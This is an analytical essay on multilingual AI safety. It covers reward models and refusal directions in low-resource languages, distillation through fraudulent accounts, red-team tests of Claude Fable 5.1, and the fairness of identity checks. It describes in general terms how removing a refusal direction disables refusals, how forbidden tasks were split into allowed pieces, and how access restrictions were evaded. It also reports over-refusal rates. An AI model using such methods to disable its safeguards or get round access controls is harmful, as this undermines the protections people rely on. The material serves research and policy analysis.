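Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, tried to find the stage at which the gap between languages appears. They trained Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on machine-translated safety examples. They compared English, Chinese, French, Portuguese and Spanish with Hausa, Igbo, Urdu, Kamba (spoken in Kenya) and Halh Mongolian. The table shows what percentage of on-topic answers to harmful requests were harmful.

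| Version of Llama 2 7B | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| After general text only | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 57.4 | 70.6 |
| After further training with a reward model | 66.0 | 78.0 |
| Meta's own chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 |

Before safety training, the model was almost equally unsafe in high-resource and low-resource languages. A gap appeared during that training, and fine-tuning on examples in a single low-resource language didn't close it.

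These rates leave out off-topic answers. Meta's chat version stayed on topic for 90.8% of requests in the high-resource languages but only 36.8% in the low-resource ones. As a share of all requests, it gave harmful help less often in the low-resource languages (about 21%) than in the high-resource ones (32%), because it was less able to answer requests in the low-resource languages. In the same study, GPT-4 still gave harmful help more often in Hausa, a low-resource language, when all requests were counted. Its rate was about 24% in Hausa and no more than 2% in any high-resource language.

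### Where the 49% to 50% comes from

A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same request. Training reduces this quantity, where R is the score and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

loss = −log σ(R(preferred answer) − R(other answer))

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the reward model in effect gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of being better, because σ(1) is about 0.73. Its accuracy is the share of new pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would achieve 50%, so a reward model with 50% accuracy gives the main model no useful guidance.

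Shen and colleagues checked their reward model because the third stage of training had made Llama 2 worse than fine-tuning alone. The reward model's accuracy in the low-resource languages averaged 49.4%, or 49.9% with an extra training technique, which is the source of the "49–50%" figure. The corresponding averages in the high-resource languages were 63.3% and 65.9%.

The result covers one reward model, which was mediocre even in the high-resource languages. Its training data came from a fairly small translation system with 1.3 billion parameters. If that system garbled both answers in a Kamba pair, no reward model could have identified the better one, so some of the failure may come from the data. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that translation added noise.

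Lucas and colleagues write that reward models perform at chance in low-resource languages "regardless of model scale". They acknowledge that the chance-level figure rests mainly on Shen and colleagues, who didn't compare reward models of different sizes. Lucas and colleagues also cite *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), which tested about two dozen reward models in 23 languages, but its results don't support the figure. The lowest average for any language was 62.8%, in Arabic, and the best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored between 81.9% and 85.2% in every language. However, the test included no language from sub-Saharan Africa, so it can't show that reward models work in Hausa.

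Newer reward models may do better. *mR3* (2025) describes one trained on 72 languages that beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on multilingual tests. Human reviewers also preferred its reasoning, including in some very low-resource languages it wasn't trained on. But evidence is still limited. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) surveyed 33 papers on using AI models to grade answers and found only eight in which at least half the languages were low-resource, six of which focused on South Asia.

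### A good ranking with the wrong scale

Accuracy can also hide the fact that a reward model gives all the answers in one language higher scores, since it might still rank the two answers correctly in every language. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, found this pattern when they gave reward models and AI judges the same content in 23 languages. Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic tended to get the highest scores, while English, French and Italian were near the bottom.

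One reward model ranked 93% of pairs correctly in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same cut-off in both languages, 23% of the English answers passed, compared with 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One answer that accepted the premise of a loaded question, why free speech leads to hate speech, failed in English with a score of −4.51 but passed in Ukrainian with +3.57.

Zhou and colleagues found that models tended to give higher scores when they were less certain about the text, though uncertainty didn't explain the whole effect. They warn that preference training could teach a model to earn better scores by switching languages, but they didn't test this. The judges they tested included open models with at least 70 billion parameters, and the bias also appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, so it isn't limited to small open models. They didn't test Hausa or Yoruba, so it is unknown whether the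 bias extends to those languages.

### Is the first stage to blame?

Shen and colleagues suspect that the root cause is too little low-resource text in the first stage of training. To test this, they repeated the fine-tuning on ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional training on multilingual text. The share of harmful answers fell from 70.6% to 68.2% in the low-resource languages and from 57.4% to 55.0% in the high-resource ones. Both fell by 2.4 points, so the gap didn't change. The additional text seems to have helped both groups slightly, which is weak evidence that a shortage of low-resource text caused the gap.

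Lucas and colleagues tested 20 safety filters on 50 dialects of English. Before extra training, the filters were 82.8% accurate in standard American English and averaged 67.1% across the dialects. Fine-tuning on dialect examples reduced the gap to 0.2 points or less. For six dialect communities, the filters still missed 5.6 to 6.4 percentage points more of the harmful content, which Lucas and colleagues take as proof that later training can't fully make up for the first stage. But the same training removed nearly all of a gap of almost 16 points, so the result could equally support the opposite view. Unlike Hausa, dialects of English also share most of their words with standard English.

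Two results from earlier sections also suggest that later training is not bound to fail. Qwen3.5-27B rarely gave harmful help in any MSafeTemp language, and GPT-5.6 Luna was nearly as safe in ten African languages as in English. Neither result shows which stage of training was responsible.

### The refusal direction

Researchers can look for the cause more directly by examining a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They average the activations for a set of harmful requests and subtract the average for a set of harmless ones:

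r = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The result, r, is called the refusal direction (or sometimes the harmfulness direction). To score a new request, they measure how far its activation, h, points along r:

score = (h · r) ÷ length of r

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but this invented example uses two. Suppose the two harmful English requests below average (5, 5) and the two harmless ones average (2, 1). Then r is (3, 4) and its length is 5. The first request's score is (4×3 + 5×4) ÷ 5 = 6.4.

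| Request | Activation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (4, 5) | 6.4 |
| English, harmful | (6, 5) | 7.6 |
| English, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| English, harmless | (3, 1) | 2.6 |
| Hausa, harmful | (2, 2.5) | 3.2 |
| Hausa, harmless | (1, 0) | 0.6 |

Suppose also that the model refuses anything above 4.5, halfway between the English averages. It then handles all four English requests correctly but answers the harmful Hausa request, even though that request scores well above the harmless Hausa one. Lowering the cut-off to 2 would fix the Hausa error but make the model refuse a harmless English request.

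Researchers can also change the activation. Adding two units of r to the harmful Hausa request's activation moves it to (3.2, 4.1), which scores 5.2, so the model refuses. Removing the component along r from the first English request's activation leaves (0.16, −0.12), which scores zero, so the model answers.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing the direction from chat models largely stopped them from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The direction therefore helps cause refusals.

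Describing refusal as a single direction in a model's activations is a simplification. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal and found a distinct direction for each. But pushing a model along any of these directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests but also more harmless ones.

### Is the direction the same in every language?

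Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in 14 languages in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. Removing the English refusal direction also disabled refusals in the other languages, and removing directions derived from German, Chinese or Thai worked almost as well. They argued that models remain easier to attack outside English because harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated in other languages. However, Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in the set, and the model was already poor at refusing harmful requests in Yoruba.

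Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (October 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik, using Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Bashkir and Tajik are in class 1 on Joshi and colleagues' scale, below Yoruba, and Belarusian is in class 3. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the model didn't refuse, before and after she removed a direction taken from each language.

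| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Removing the English refusal direction reduced refusals in every language, but removing the Bashkir one barely affected English. Because the model already refused so little in Bashkir and Tajik, Ivanova calculated how much of the gap to 100% non-refusal each removal closed. Removing the English direction raised the Tajik rate from 92.0% to 99.1%, closing 89% of the gap. She concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusals in any language. That seems too strong for Tajik, since removing its direction closed 63% of the gap in Belarusian.

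Adding the English direction restored some refusals. The share of harmful requests the model didn't refuse fell from 92% to 43% in Tajik, from 88% to 41% in Bashkir, and from about 25% to 1% in Belarusian. Belarusian probably benefits from its similarity to Russian, which has abundant text.

Wang and colleagues limited their claim to languages in which a model already refuses reliably, so these results don't contradict it, but they do show that it can't be extended to every language. Ivanova used only one model, and no native speaker checked the machine translations. The Bashkir signal lined up best with the English one at a later layer than the one she used, so a different layer might have given a stronger direction. Because any response other than a refusal counts against the model, garbled answers probably inflate the Bashkir and Tajik rates.

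Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, found a bleaker result in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They calculated r separately in each language and measured how much of the English r it contained. In the invented example, the Hausa direction is (1, 2.5) and contains 52% of the English one. In the real models, the figure was under 10%, and often negative, in 11 of the 12 reported combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. For literal Hausa translations, the figure was 1% in Qwen2.5 and slightly below zero in Mistral and Llama.

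Rewriting the requests to fit local culture made little difference to these figures. The models also had an average probability of only about 1% of beginning an answer with a standard refusal phrase. Poor command of the language could explain some of this, since the models often repeated themselves or switched languages. But in one case Mistral gave a harmful answer in coherent Swahili, so it evidently understood the request.

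### A signal that doesn't lead to refusal

That Swahili answer is an example of what usually goes wrong, according to *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, June 2026). Aziz, Hanif and Koto tested Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones: Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Swahili and Yoruba.

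The researchers built a direction from ten high-resource languages and checked how often a harmful request scored above a harmless one. The rate was above 85% in most languages, including some in which the model rarely refused, compared with 50% for guessing. Harmful requests in low-resource languages scored lower overall, as in the invented example, and the researchers had to add more of the direction to get a refusal. *Minionese* likewise describes a refusal mechanism that still works but isn't triggered.

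The correction that Aziz and colleagues tested uses a simple classifier to classify the request as harmful or harmless from the activation. They trained the classifier on the high-resource languages and adjusted it with just 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. The method adds the direction if the classifier labels the request harmful and removes it otherwise. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused minus the percentage of harmless ones refused, averaged over the six languages.

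| Model | No correction | Classifier trained on high-resource languages only | With 64 target-language examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |

Across the three models, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose from 9.8% to 12.7%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed. The outcome was worse in Yoruba, where the corrected Qwen refused 87.2% of harmful requests but also 48.6% of harmless ones, up from 39.8%. The AI judge tended to misclassify other responses as refusals, so the true rates are probably somewhat lower.

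The harmful requests that still got through after the correction suggest that models fail for different reasons. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of these requests harmless. In Qwen, it had labelled 68% of them harmful, but adding the direction still didn't produce a refusal. Better calibration would therefore help Gemma much more than Qwen.

The direction may also partly separate topics rather than harm, because the harmful requests came from collections of attacks and the harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions. MSafeTemp's matched pairs, which differ by only a phrase, would be a harder test. The results also conflict with Oppong and colleagues' finding that Qwen's Swahili direction pointed slightly away from the English one. The two teams used neighbouring layers of Qwen, so the disagreement more likely comes from their different requests or from pooling ten languages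 instead of using English alone.

Sometimes the model doesn't understand the request. Anyanwu and colleagues found that models that refused more requests in English gave less harmful help, with a correlation of −0.84. The correlation was only −0.41 in Yoruba, because a model that didn't understand a request could do little harm without refusing it.

Ivanova, Oppong and colleagues, and Aziz and colleagues all used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, so their findings may not apply to closed models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Outsiders can't read or change the activations of those models, and no comparable results for such models appear to be public. The reward model figure and the Llama 2 training experiments have the same limitation and are older.

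### Three suspected causes of false positives

Most models in the earlier tests refused fewer harmless requests in African languages than in English, but some refused more. Researchers have suggested three reasons why a safety control might block harmless text in a low-resource language.

One possible reason is that a harmless local expression can resemble a dangerous English one. The Hausa verb *kashe*, for example, means "to kill", but people also use it for switching off a light or spending money. A model that mostly associates the word with killing might refuse a question about household spending. Lucas and colleagues suggest that this kind of confusion causes false refusals, but they don't test it. A researcher could test it by sending a model pairs of harmless Hausa questions, one with such a word and one without, and comparing how often it refuses each.

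A second possible cause is translated training data, which one study has partly tested. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, human editors had to restore harmful meaning that Google Translate had softened. If translation also softens the requests, a model trained on them could learn to refuse mild ones. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 human-corrected Hausa examples, then tried adding 7,000 uncorrected ones. They also applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no separate reward model. Every version refused all 500 harmful requests, so the versions differed only on other measures.

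| Training | Harmless requests refused (%) | Helpfulness on harmless requests (0–100) | Language quality of refusals (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 25.6 | 2.1 |
| Corrected examples | 40.5 | 18.0 | 23.8 |
| Corrected and uncorrected examples | 24.5 | 26.0 | 35.0 |
| Corrected examples, then DPO | 11.0 | 25.5 | 2.3 |
| Corrected and uncorrected examples, then DPO | 11.0 | 23.5 | 3.6 |

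Adding the uncorrected translations reduced false refusals, the opposite of what the theory predicts. But it also more than tripled the number of examples, so the benefit of quantity may have outweighed the harm from bad translation. A fair test would compare equal numbers of corrected and uncorrected examples. A simpler possible explanation for the very high rate of false refusals after the first round is that the model learned to respond to Hausa by refusing, because the editors had made sure that the preferred answers were refusals. DPO seems to solve the problem, but its results are so close to the untrained model's that it may mostly have undone the earlier training.

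A third possible cause is that the harm categories were written for another society. The same researchers dropped four of the 19 categories in their English source (copyright, privacy violations, white-collar crime and animal abuse) because they considered them Western or unimportant in Hausa-speaking areas. They didn't train a second model with those categories included, so we don't know whether dropping them prevented any false refusals. Dropping them could also remove protection that people want. For example, a woman in Kano whose former husband threatens to publish her private messages would probably consider privacy important.

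## Do the safety gains justify the exclusion?

A nurse in Bukavu who can't open a Claude account is worse off whether or not the rule that excludes her prevents any harm. AI companies have good evidence that their controls catch misuse, and some evidence that the strongest controls are hard to bypass, but they don't appear to have published any measure of how much harm the controls prevent. The argument that the safety gains justify the exclusion is therefore partly guesswork. It is much stronger for a temporary restriction on a dangerous capability than for checks that turn away ordinary users of ordinary models.

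### Copying through false accounts

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of training their models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies used resellers that run networks of false accounts. One network controlled more than 20,000 accounts at once.

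Anthropic identified the companies from internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, information from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular researchers at DeepSeek. OpenAI made a similar complaint to a US House committee. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' answers. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's claims as allegations, and none of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

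Copying a model can be a safety risk because the copy may not refuse the same requests. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep safeguards such as those against helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to stop competitors from copying its product, so these controls protect its revenue as well as the public.

The figures are strong evidence of misuse but weak evidence that the controls prevented it. Companies in a country that Anthropic excludes still got 16 million answers. When Anthropic banned an account, the resellers replaced it with another. Anthropic caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training. But when a new Claude model came out during the campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

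Losing one account barely affects a company that can pay for thousands, but a student has only one. The resellers also mixed the copying traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Some of those customers may well have been ordinary people in unsupported countries, and banning the whole network would have cut them off too.

Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people had most often used to set up false accounts. A university student or two-person start-up in Lilongwe would use the same routes. Anthropic hasn't said how many genuine applicants the stricter checks reject.

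### How outside testers fared against Fable 5.1

The evidence is better for the filters on Anthropic's strongest models. According to Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, an outside team, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to defeat the model's cybersecurity safeguards. It didn't find a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, or produce a complete working attack with Fable 5.1 alone. The team's most promising method was to split a forbidden task into pieces that the filters allowed, but weaker models would have helped with those pieces too. Another firm, 10a Labs, tried about 6,700 prompts without success.

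An automated attacker with 400 calls and the ability to rewind after a failure did slightly better. It got harmful help 4.5% of the time from Fable 5.1 and 4.6% of the time from Fable 5. The safeguards were also less reliable on biological weapons, where the share of safe responses in longer conversations through the API fell from 94% with Fable 5 to 73% with Fable 5.1.

Anthropic says its automated audit of the model's behaviour does not cover differences between languages. The audit is separate from the jailbreak tests, but this gap means that a weakness in Hausa, like those in some open models, could go unnoticed.

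Anthropic found that with the filters on, Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well on cybersecurity tasks as Opus 4.8, the weaker model that handles flagged requests. Anyone whose request is flagged therefore loses the difference in ability between the two models. That includes an honest security researcher in Nairobi who hasn't been through Anthropic's verification programme, though she still gets an answer. The filters don't affect her other work, whereas a country list that excluded Kenya would deny her the whole service.

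### A ban is not the same as a harm prevented

The number of accounts a company bans doesn't measure how much harm it prevented. A company that bans 1,000 accounts for writing scam messages has evidently found some scammers, but the count doesn't show how many it missed, how many came back under other names or whether fewer people lost money. If all 1,000 switched to a different model the next day, the company would have fewer scammers on its service, but the victims would be no better off. Even a rise in bans is ambiguous, since it could come from better detection or from more abuse.

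A jailbreak test is more informative because it shows whether a control can withstand an attack. But it can't show whether anyone would have carried out the attack without the control. To find out, researchers need to compare what happens with and without it.

Cybersecurity came close to providing such a comparison in 2026. In April, Anthropic restricted its Mythos Preview model to selected defenders. About five months later, the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) had an open-weight model, GLM-5.3, that could also build complete attacks on software by itself. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so no company decides who may use it. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques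 failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

If Anthropic's restriction had been preventing a large number of attacks, attacks should have risen sharply soon after GLM-5.3 was released. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) recalls arguing in the autumn that they hadn't. More than a month after the release, he saw little public evidence of change. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have increased the number of security incidents but left the world "more or less fine".

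Critical flaws in widely used software were then disclosed in a rush that some people called "Black October". On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was nervous about it. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for what he now expected, which was a costly period in which the whole industry has to change how it works with software.

Lambert's observations fit two explanations. The danger may have been exaggerated from the start, or Anthropic's partners may have used the five months to fix the flaws that attackers would otherwise have exploited first, in which case the restriction is one reason so little happened. The October disclosures are hard to interpret because defenders also use these models to find flaws.

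Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. A report listed in *Open-weight models*, a collection by the research group Epoch AI, describes using GLM-5.3 to write working exploits from security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but hadn't yet reached users. The model did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Lambert points out that an attacker would still have to set up a website and get Firefox users to visit it.

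### When the same ability can be downloaded

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka counted back to the first day that a publicly available closed model had matched Kimi's score on an index of general ability, which Fable 5.1 did at the start of September. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Closed-model developers may have reached these scores earlier with unreleased models, so their real lead could be longer.

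Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. In October 2026 GLM-5.3 performed at the level that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two slightly older open models and measured a gap of four to seven months. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

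If these gaps hold, an attacker whom Anthropic rejects will be able to download a model that gives comparable help with hacking within about half a year. That model may also refuse fewer requests. The safety non-profit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, the previous version, a series of tasks in offensive hacking and in biology that could be misused, and it refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Restricting a closed model can therefore delay an attacker but probably can't stop him for long.

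Open models also make exclusion less harmful. A developer in Addis Ababa can't use Claude, but she could use Kimi, which is about three months behind. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that, at Kimi's launch, Moonshot's hosted version cost half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. She could also use OpenAI's models, which are available in Ethiopia. Some useful models work without an account or a phone signal. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model stored on the phone.

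Attackers can probably take advantage of this more easily than ordinary users. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a model (Shen, 2026, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, *South China Morning Post*). Even at half a byte per parameter, it would need 1.4 terabytes of memory, nearly 90 times as much as a laptop with 16 gigabytes. A well-funded criminal group can rent suitable machines. Most people would have to use a company that runs the model for them, which will usually want a payment card and may run short of capacity. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it couldn't meet demand (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*), although releasing the weights lets other companies offer the model too.

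Language adds to the difference. GPT-OSS-20B is small enough to run on a good laptop, but in Azime and colleagues' tests it wrote African languages far worse than the closed model GPT-5.6 Luna. Raschka's three-month lag is for general ability, and a Hausa speaker who has to use an open model could be much further behind. An attacker who writes in English does not have this disadvantage. Open models may therefore undo more of a restriction's safety benefit than of the harm it does to speakers of low-resource languages.

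Switching can also leave people less safe. Lucas and colleagues argue that wrongful refusals push users towards less regulated alternatives. If a teacher in Addis Ababa replaces Claude with a model that refuses almost nothing, her students lose whatever protection Claude's safeguards would have given them.

### Counting the honest people turned away

In this invented example, 100,000 people in each of two regions apply for access to a model, and 100 in each region intend to misuse it. The company's identity check stops 60 of those 100 in each region. It also wrongly rejects 2% of honest applicants in region A and 15% in region B, where documents are older and cameras are worse. The 15% figure is plausible because three of the five products in the US government's test rejected about that share of genuine people.

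The last two rows show how much harm each malicious person would have to do, on average, for the check to be worthwhile, assuming that rejection costs an honest person $100 in lost time and opportunities.

| | Region A | Region B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest applicants | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| Honest applicants rejected | 1,998 | 14,985 |
| Honest people rejected per malicious person stopped, if the check stops 60 | 33 | 250 |
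| The same, if it stops 20 | 100 | 749 |
| Harm needed to justify the check, if it stops 60 | $3,330 | about $25,000 |
| Harm needed to justify the check, if it stops 20 | about $10,000 | about $75,000 |

A scammer who would have taken $500 from each of 20 people does $10,000 of damage. Stopping 60 scammers like him would easily justify the check in region A, and stopping 20 would barely justify it. Neither number would justify it in region B. Only the damage he couldn't have done without the model should count. If he would have cheated 15 of those people with messages he wrote himself, stopping him prevents $2,500 of harm, and at that amount per scammer the check isn't justified in either region.

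The example also shows why it is misleading to ask only whether a control is better than nothing. The check in region B rejects 12,987 more honest people than the one in region A but stops no more malicious people. If the company could achieve region A's error rate in region B, the harm prevented can't justify those extra rejections, however great it is.

Open models change the sums on both sides. Let *r* be the number of honest people rejected, *s* the number of malicious people stopped, and *c* the cost of a rejection when no substitute exists. If honest people recover a share *b* of what they lost by using another model, and malicious people still do a share *a* of their intended harm that way, the harm needed to justify the check is:

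(r ÷ s) × c × (1 − b) ÷ (1 − a)

When *a* and *b* are equal, they cancel out. The check then prevents less harm and burdens honest users less, but the answer stays the same. It changes only if substitutes are more useful to one group than the other. Suppose attackers in region B can still do 80% of their intended harm with an open model, while honest users recover only 50% of what they lost because they have trouble paying for the model or need it in Hausa. The threshold then rises from about $25,000 to about $62,000. If the two shares are reversed, it falls to about $10,000.

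Three of the numbers in this calculation are especially hard to get. Companies don't know how many malicious applicants they have missed, and outsiders don't know how many honest people companies have rejected. The third number is the $100, which is more than a month's income at the World Bank's threshold for a low-income economy ($1,135 per person a year). If a company measured the cost of rejection by how much people would pay to avoid it, the poorest applicants would count for least because they have the least to spend, and the cost of excluding Malawi could look small.

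### Putting catastrophic risks first

People who put security first may object to weighing an engineered epidemic against a lost subscription in this way, because an epidemic can't be undone, while a rejected applicant can try again, use something else or do without. An epidemic would also reach Lilongwe and Kano, where hospitals have less capacity to treat the victims, so strict controls might benefit the same people they inconvenience.

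The numbers partly support this argument. Suppose the worst attack would cost $1 trillion. The check in region B stops 60 malicious people, so it would be worthwhile if each of them had at least a one in 40 million chance of carrying out such an attack with the model's help.

But nobody knows whether the real chance is higher or lower than that. If it is one in a million, the same reasoning would justify turning away 10,000 honest people for every malicious one. At one in a billion, the check in region B isn't justified even when it works as intended. A company that doesn't estimate the chance can use this reasoning to defend any amount of exclusion.

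The argument also supports only those controls that keep people away from the dangerous ability. Anthropic's filters already send hacking requests to a weaker model, so it doesn't have to shut the nurse in Bukavu out of Claude to keep her from getting its best help with hacking. A supporter of the country list could fairly reply that filters sometimes fail, as the automated attacker showed, and that a second barrier would catch some of what they miss. But three companies got past the country list with 24,000 false accounts, so although it will keep the nurse out, it is unlikely to stop a skilled and well-funded attacker.

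The security argument is strongest for restrictions like the one on Mythos Preview, which applied to one unusually dangerous model and gave selected defenders time that they used to find flaws in critical software. GLM-5.3 has since made much of the model's ability available to everyone, so the case for keeping that restriction is weakening, though a stronger new model may justify another short one. The main weakness of Anthropic's approach was its choice of defenders, almost all of whom seem to have been in rich countries. A bank in Lilongwe, for example, will have to defend against attacks using GLM-5.3 without having had the same five months to prepare its software.

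### Matching the check to the risk

An AI company could follow the Financial Action Task Force's principle of simpler checks for low-risk customers. It might ask for a phone number from someone who wants farming advice and for documents from someone who wants to write exploits. OpenAI and Anthropic already do this to some extent.

Suppose 1,000 of region B's 100,000 applicants want the most dangerous model, and 50 of the 100 malicious people are among them. If the company checks only those 1,000, it wrongly rejects about 143 honest people and stops 30 malicious ones. That is about five honest people rejected for each malicious person stopped, instead of 250. The other 50 malicious people get the ordinary model without an identity check, so the scheme works only if the ordinary model can't help them do much damage.

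The best objection is that a company can't always see the risk in advance. Anthropic's example of the kind of prompt the copiers used asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst who supports conclusions with complete reasoning, which sounds like ordinary office work. The purpose became clear only when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Individual accounts needn't have looked unusual either. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts averages about 670 each, and a small advice service for farmers could easily send more.

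A company that checked only large or suspicious customers might therefore have missed the whole operation. Requiring ID from everyone would at least have made each false account more expensive to create. But Anthropic found the copiers by comparing traffic across accounts, which doesn't require identity documents. The objection therefore supports monitoring patterns of use more than it supports checking every customer's documents.

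A more serious difficulty is how companies judge risk. If a company treats an applicant's country as a sign of danger, honest people in Mali will face the heaviest checks, however ordinary their requests. Banks used much the same reasoning when they dropped Somali money-transfer firms. Checks would be fairer if they depended mainly on what the applicant wanted to do and how the account was used.

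### Should everyone face the same error rate?

A Nigerian with a valid passport has a reasonable complaint if she is more likely to be rejected than a German because the software was trained to read German passports first. Lucas and colleagues make a similar complaint about language. They want a multilingual product's safety claims judged as a "distributional promise", meaning that each group should get the protection the company advertises and a good average isn't enough. They regard wrongful refusals as a problem of fairness and governance as well as convenience, because a high rate can amount to "soft" censorship.

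Strict equality can make people worse off, however. A company could equalise the error rates in the example by raising region A's to 15%, which would reject nearly 13,000 more honest people without helping anyone in region B. It could also make a filter miss as much harm in English as it does in Burmese. Either change would satisfy a rule that required only equal rates.

Companies would also have to choose which rates to equalise across languages. In the earlier example of a filter that worked poorly in one language, the company could match English on the share of harmless requests blocked or the share of harmful ones caught, but not both. Speakers of the language could reasonably disagree about which to choose.

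The burden can differ between regions even when error rates are identical. Suppose a check stops 60% of malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of honest ones everywhere, and a third region has only 10 malicious people among its 100,000 applicants. The check rejects about 333 honest people there for every malicious person it stops, ten times as many as in region A. Residents could say, with some justification, that they are bearing the burden of a problem that mostly comes from elsewhere.

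Lucas and colleagues' proposal that companies publish the gaps between languages avoids some of these problems because it doesn't demand identical rates. Companies would also have to state clearly where a system falls short of the required standard. A maximum error rate for every group would also avoid the worst outcome, in which a company complies by treating everyone equally badly. But if no available filter met the limit in a language, a company could still comply by withdrawing the service, which would exclude everyone who speaks that language.

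### Who should decide what counts as harm?

All the arguments so far depend on definitions of harm and misuse, which at present come mostly from a few companies in the United States. Lucas and colleagues object to this arrangement using decolonial theory, which studies how colonial power relations persist after colonial rule ends. They use the term "algorithmic coloniality" for AI systems that treat the assumptions of a dominant culture, usually Western and English-speaking, as universal. They argue that adding more languages wouldn't solve the problem if the same people still decided what the problems are and what counts as success.

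Lucas and colleagues want the affected communities to help define harm. In a project with children and teachers in Nigeria, for example, concerns about access to electricity and sustainable farming shaped how people understood the harms of AI. They also want communities to be able to refuse to take part, or to allow research on their language data but not commercial use. They want to follow the example of Te Hiku Media in New Zealand, where Māori communities kept control of recordings of their language.

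One objection is that any worldwide safety standard would be a form of cultural imperialism. Lucas and colleagues reply by distinguishing global harms from local ones, as the Aya project's dataset of harmful requests does. The same rules would apply to everyone for global harms, such as child sexual abuse material and instructions for making weapons, while communities would define local harms, such as caste-based slurs. They argue that without any common standards, speakers of low-resource languages would have no remedy when a model produced dangerous output in their language.

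This answer leaves open who would write the list of global harms. If American companies wrote it, they would still be making the most important decisions. Cyberattacks also fit poorly into the scheme, because a community that considered some kind of hacking acceptable would be deciding for victims in other countries.

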